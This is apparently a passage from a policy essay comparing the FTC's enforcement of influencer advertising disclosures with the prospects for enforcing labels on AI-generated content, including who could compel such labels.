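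More fundamentally, the measure can't distinguish better disclosure from more advertising. Suppose an influencer publishes 100 posts a month, ten of them paid, and tags one of the ten. If she later tags three of the ten, the tagged share of all her posts rises from 1% to 3%, and her disclosure rate triples to 30%. If she instead publishes 30 paid posts among her 100 and tags three, the tagged share rises by the same amount, but her disclosure rate stays at 10% and her followers see 27 undisclosed ads a month instead of nine. Rishabh's figures are consistent with either explanation. To tell them apart, someone would have to identify the paid posts, as Public Citizen tried to do.

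Average likes per post roughly doubled among the warned influencers, from 437,000 to 913,000, but tripled in the foreign comparison group. Rishabh suggests that the relative decline came from followers punishing influencers who had misled them. Faster growth of Instagram in other countries would produce the same pattern.

The letters and the news about them probably led to some extra disclosures in a group that still left most of its advertisements without a proper one. That may well have been worth a few weeks of staff time. But the FTC had described 90 violations or possible violations to the people responsible, sent reminders to 21 of those people, and taken no further public action by March 2019, so those who continued learned that they could.

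### Disclosure rates elsewhere

Larger studies don't suggest that the campaign produced widespread compliance. Ershov, He and Seiler examined more than 100 million Twitter posts about brands and estimated that influencers had failed to disclose 96% of the sponsored ones. That share fell only slightly over the years, despite stronger enforcement. They inferred which posts were sponsored from their resemblance to openly sponsored ones, so the estimate depends on that method's accuracy. But even if half of the posts they classified as undisclosed ads were not ads, 92% of the remaining sponsored posts would still lack a disclosure.

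Stricter rules can also change how much people advertise. Ershov and Mitchell (2025) studied Instagram influencers in Spain and in Germany, which had tightened its disclosure rules, and found that sponsored content rose under the stricter rules. According to Rishabh's summary, an earlier version of their work found increases in both disclosed and undisclosed advertisements. This may be because followers who expect a notice on paid posts put more trust in posts without one, which makes hidden advertisements more valuable to brands. Labels on AI content could have the same side effect, because an unlabelled fake may look more genuine to people used to seeing labels. An agency should therefore count the unlabelled items that deceive people as well as the labelled ones.

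The most encouraging figure comes from Britain, where the ASA found in 2024 that influencers had adequately disclosed 57% of likely advertisements on Instagram and TikTok, up from 35% in its earlier survey of Instagram stories. The surveys covered different accounts and formats, so some of the increase may not reflect a change in behaviour. The ASA can't fine anyone, but it publishes the names of influencers who keep breaking the rules and has bought advertisements on Instagram to warn their followers. In 2020 Britain's competition regulator also got Instagram to promise to ask users to confirm whether a post was paid, use software to look for hidden advertisements, and report them to the brands concerned.

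Nobody has separately measured the effects of the ASA, the competition regulator, Instagram and the influencers' agents, which were all acting at once. Instagram may deserve the credit, because its on-screen question reaches every influencer at the moment of posting. The figures of 57% in Britain and 4% on Twitter don't show that British enforcement is 14 times better, because the platforms, the years and the ways of identifying advertisements all differ.

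### What carries over to AI labels

An agency enforcing labels on AI content has some advantages that the FTC lacked in 2017. One is that the EU's AI Act and New York's law on synthetic performers both allow a fine for a first violation, so a warning letter under either is backed by a possible penalty. The FTC now has this advantage against AI-made reviewers, but not against an AI-made picture whose only problem is a missing notice.

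The FTC also had to spend much of its effort explaining what counts as a disclosure. People who wanted to comply wrote "#sp", which others could then claim was enough. A regulator of AI labels can avoid years of this by prescribing a few acceptable words and positions from the start, and by getting platforms to offer them as a button. It would then have an easier case against anyone who chose something vaguer.

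Undisclosed AI use may be harder to prove than undisclosed payment. A hidden payment involves at least two parties, and either may keep a contract or bank record, or resent the other enough to report the deal. One person can make a fake photograph without anyone else knowing, although the provider may have a log of the request if that person used a commercial image generator. Payment is also fairly easy to define, whereas a photograph can be anywhere between lightly retouched and wholly synthetic, so more publishers will disagree in good faith with the agency about whether they needed a label.

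The biggest difference is who else the agency can turn to. Most hidden endorsements involve a seller, because the violation is concealing a connection to one. The seller chooses the influencers, writes their contracts and can refuse to pay for a post without a disclosure. The FTC could therefore, at least in principle, police nearly every violation through a seller.

In practice, brands were less of a chokepoint than this suggests. The 1,400 posts in the 2019 complaint promoted more than 500 brands, an average of fewer than three posts per brand and about 70 per influencer. The complaint started from a list of influencers, which exaggerates the contrast, since each brand had probably hired others who weren't on the list. Still, an agency that can bring only a handful of cases a year can act against very few of 500 brands. The Lord & Taylor case covered 50 influencers hired for a single weekend,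 but most brands don't hire that many at once.

AI system providers are far more concentrated. They also have more control over marks than Lord & Taylor had over its influencers' disclosures, because they add the marks themselves.

But AI providers have less leverage over their customers than brands have over influencers, because the customers are the ones paying. An influencer who refuses a brand's disclosure terms loses a fee, while a customer who dislikes a provider's watermark can switch to a competitor. Some providers have also charged customers to remove visible labels. Providers are therefore likely to keep insisting on marks only if the regulator makes their competitors mark files too.

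A provider also can't take over the brand's role for visible labels, because it doesn't know where a picture will appear. Somebody closer to publication has to take on that role, and some kinds of AI content involve a party with both a contract and money at stake.

| AI content | Who can attach conditions to money or access | What it could demand |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement with an invented customer | The advertiser, which pays the agency and the influencers | A declaration of AI use, the source files, and a label before payment |
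| Output of an app built on another company's model | The model developer, through its licence | Working marks, with loss of access for removing them |
| Videos that earn a share of advertising revenue | The platform that pays the creator | A label on realistic AI content before it pays |
| Songs uploaded for royalties | The streaming service or distributor | A declaration of AI use, and no royalties for faked plays |
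| A fake cure sold through an anonymous account | The payment company and the advertising platform | Proof of identity, and an end to service after repeated complaints |
| A political fake that someone posts for nothing | Nobody | |
| An intimate fake made with a downloaded model and shared privately | Nobody | |

The advertiser is the easiest of these for a regulator to use, because it has the same role as in the endorsement cases. A brace maker that already requires influencers to disclose its payments can add a sentence about AI to the same contract. The American approach has an advantage here because the FTC's Guides hold advertisers responsible for the endorsements they use, while under the AI Act a company that leaves the choice of tools entirely to its advertising agency may owe no label. If European legislators made the advertiser responsible whenever the finished advertisement needs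 a label, companies would no longer benefit from not asking which tools their agency used.

Platforms that share revenue with creators have more power over them than most platforms use. YouTube already says it may suspend creators from its payment programme if they repeatedly fail to disclose realistic AI content. A creator who depends on that income has about as much reason to comply as an influencer under contract to a brand. Regulators can encourage other platforms to adopt similar terms and use test accounts to check whether the platforms enforce them. But platforms also earn money from popular unlabelled videos, so they have a weaker motive to enforce disclosure than a company that has just signed an FTC order.

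The FTC has begun to scrutinise these intermediaries more closely, but for fraud rather than labels. In a speech, Mufarrige cited a $5 million settlement with the payment company Paddle over its role in deceptive technical support schemes, and a January 2026 request that a court hold other payment processors in contempt of a 2015 order. Newsroom America reports that in September the agency asked for comments on whether to act against platforms whose ad-optimisation tools may help impostors find victims. If it does act, the makers of AI-generated celebrity endorsements would be among the sellers most affected.

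The last two rows of the table have no counterpart in the FTC's endorsement campaigns. When a volunteer makes a fake recording of a candidate at home with a downloaded model and posts it for free, no advertiser has signed a contract and no company can withhold payment. A platform may still label or remove the recording, but the FTC's experience with brands gives an agency no method for getting it labeled in the first place.
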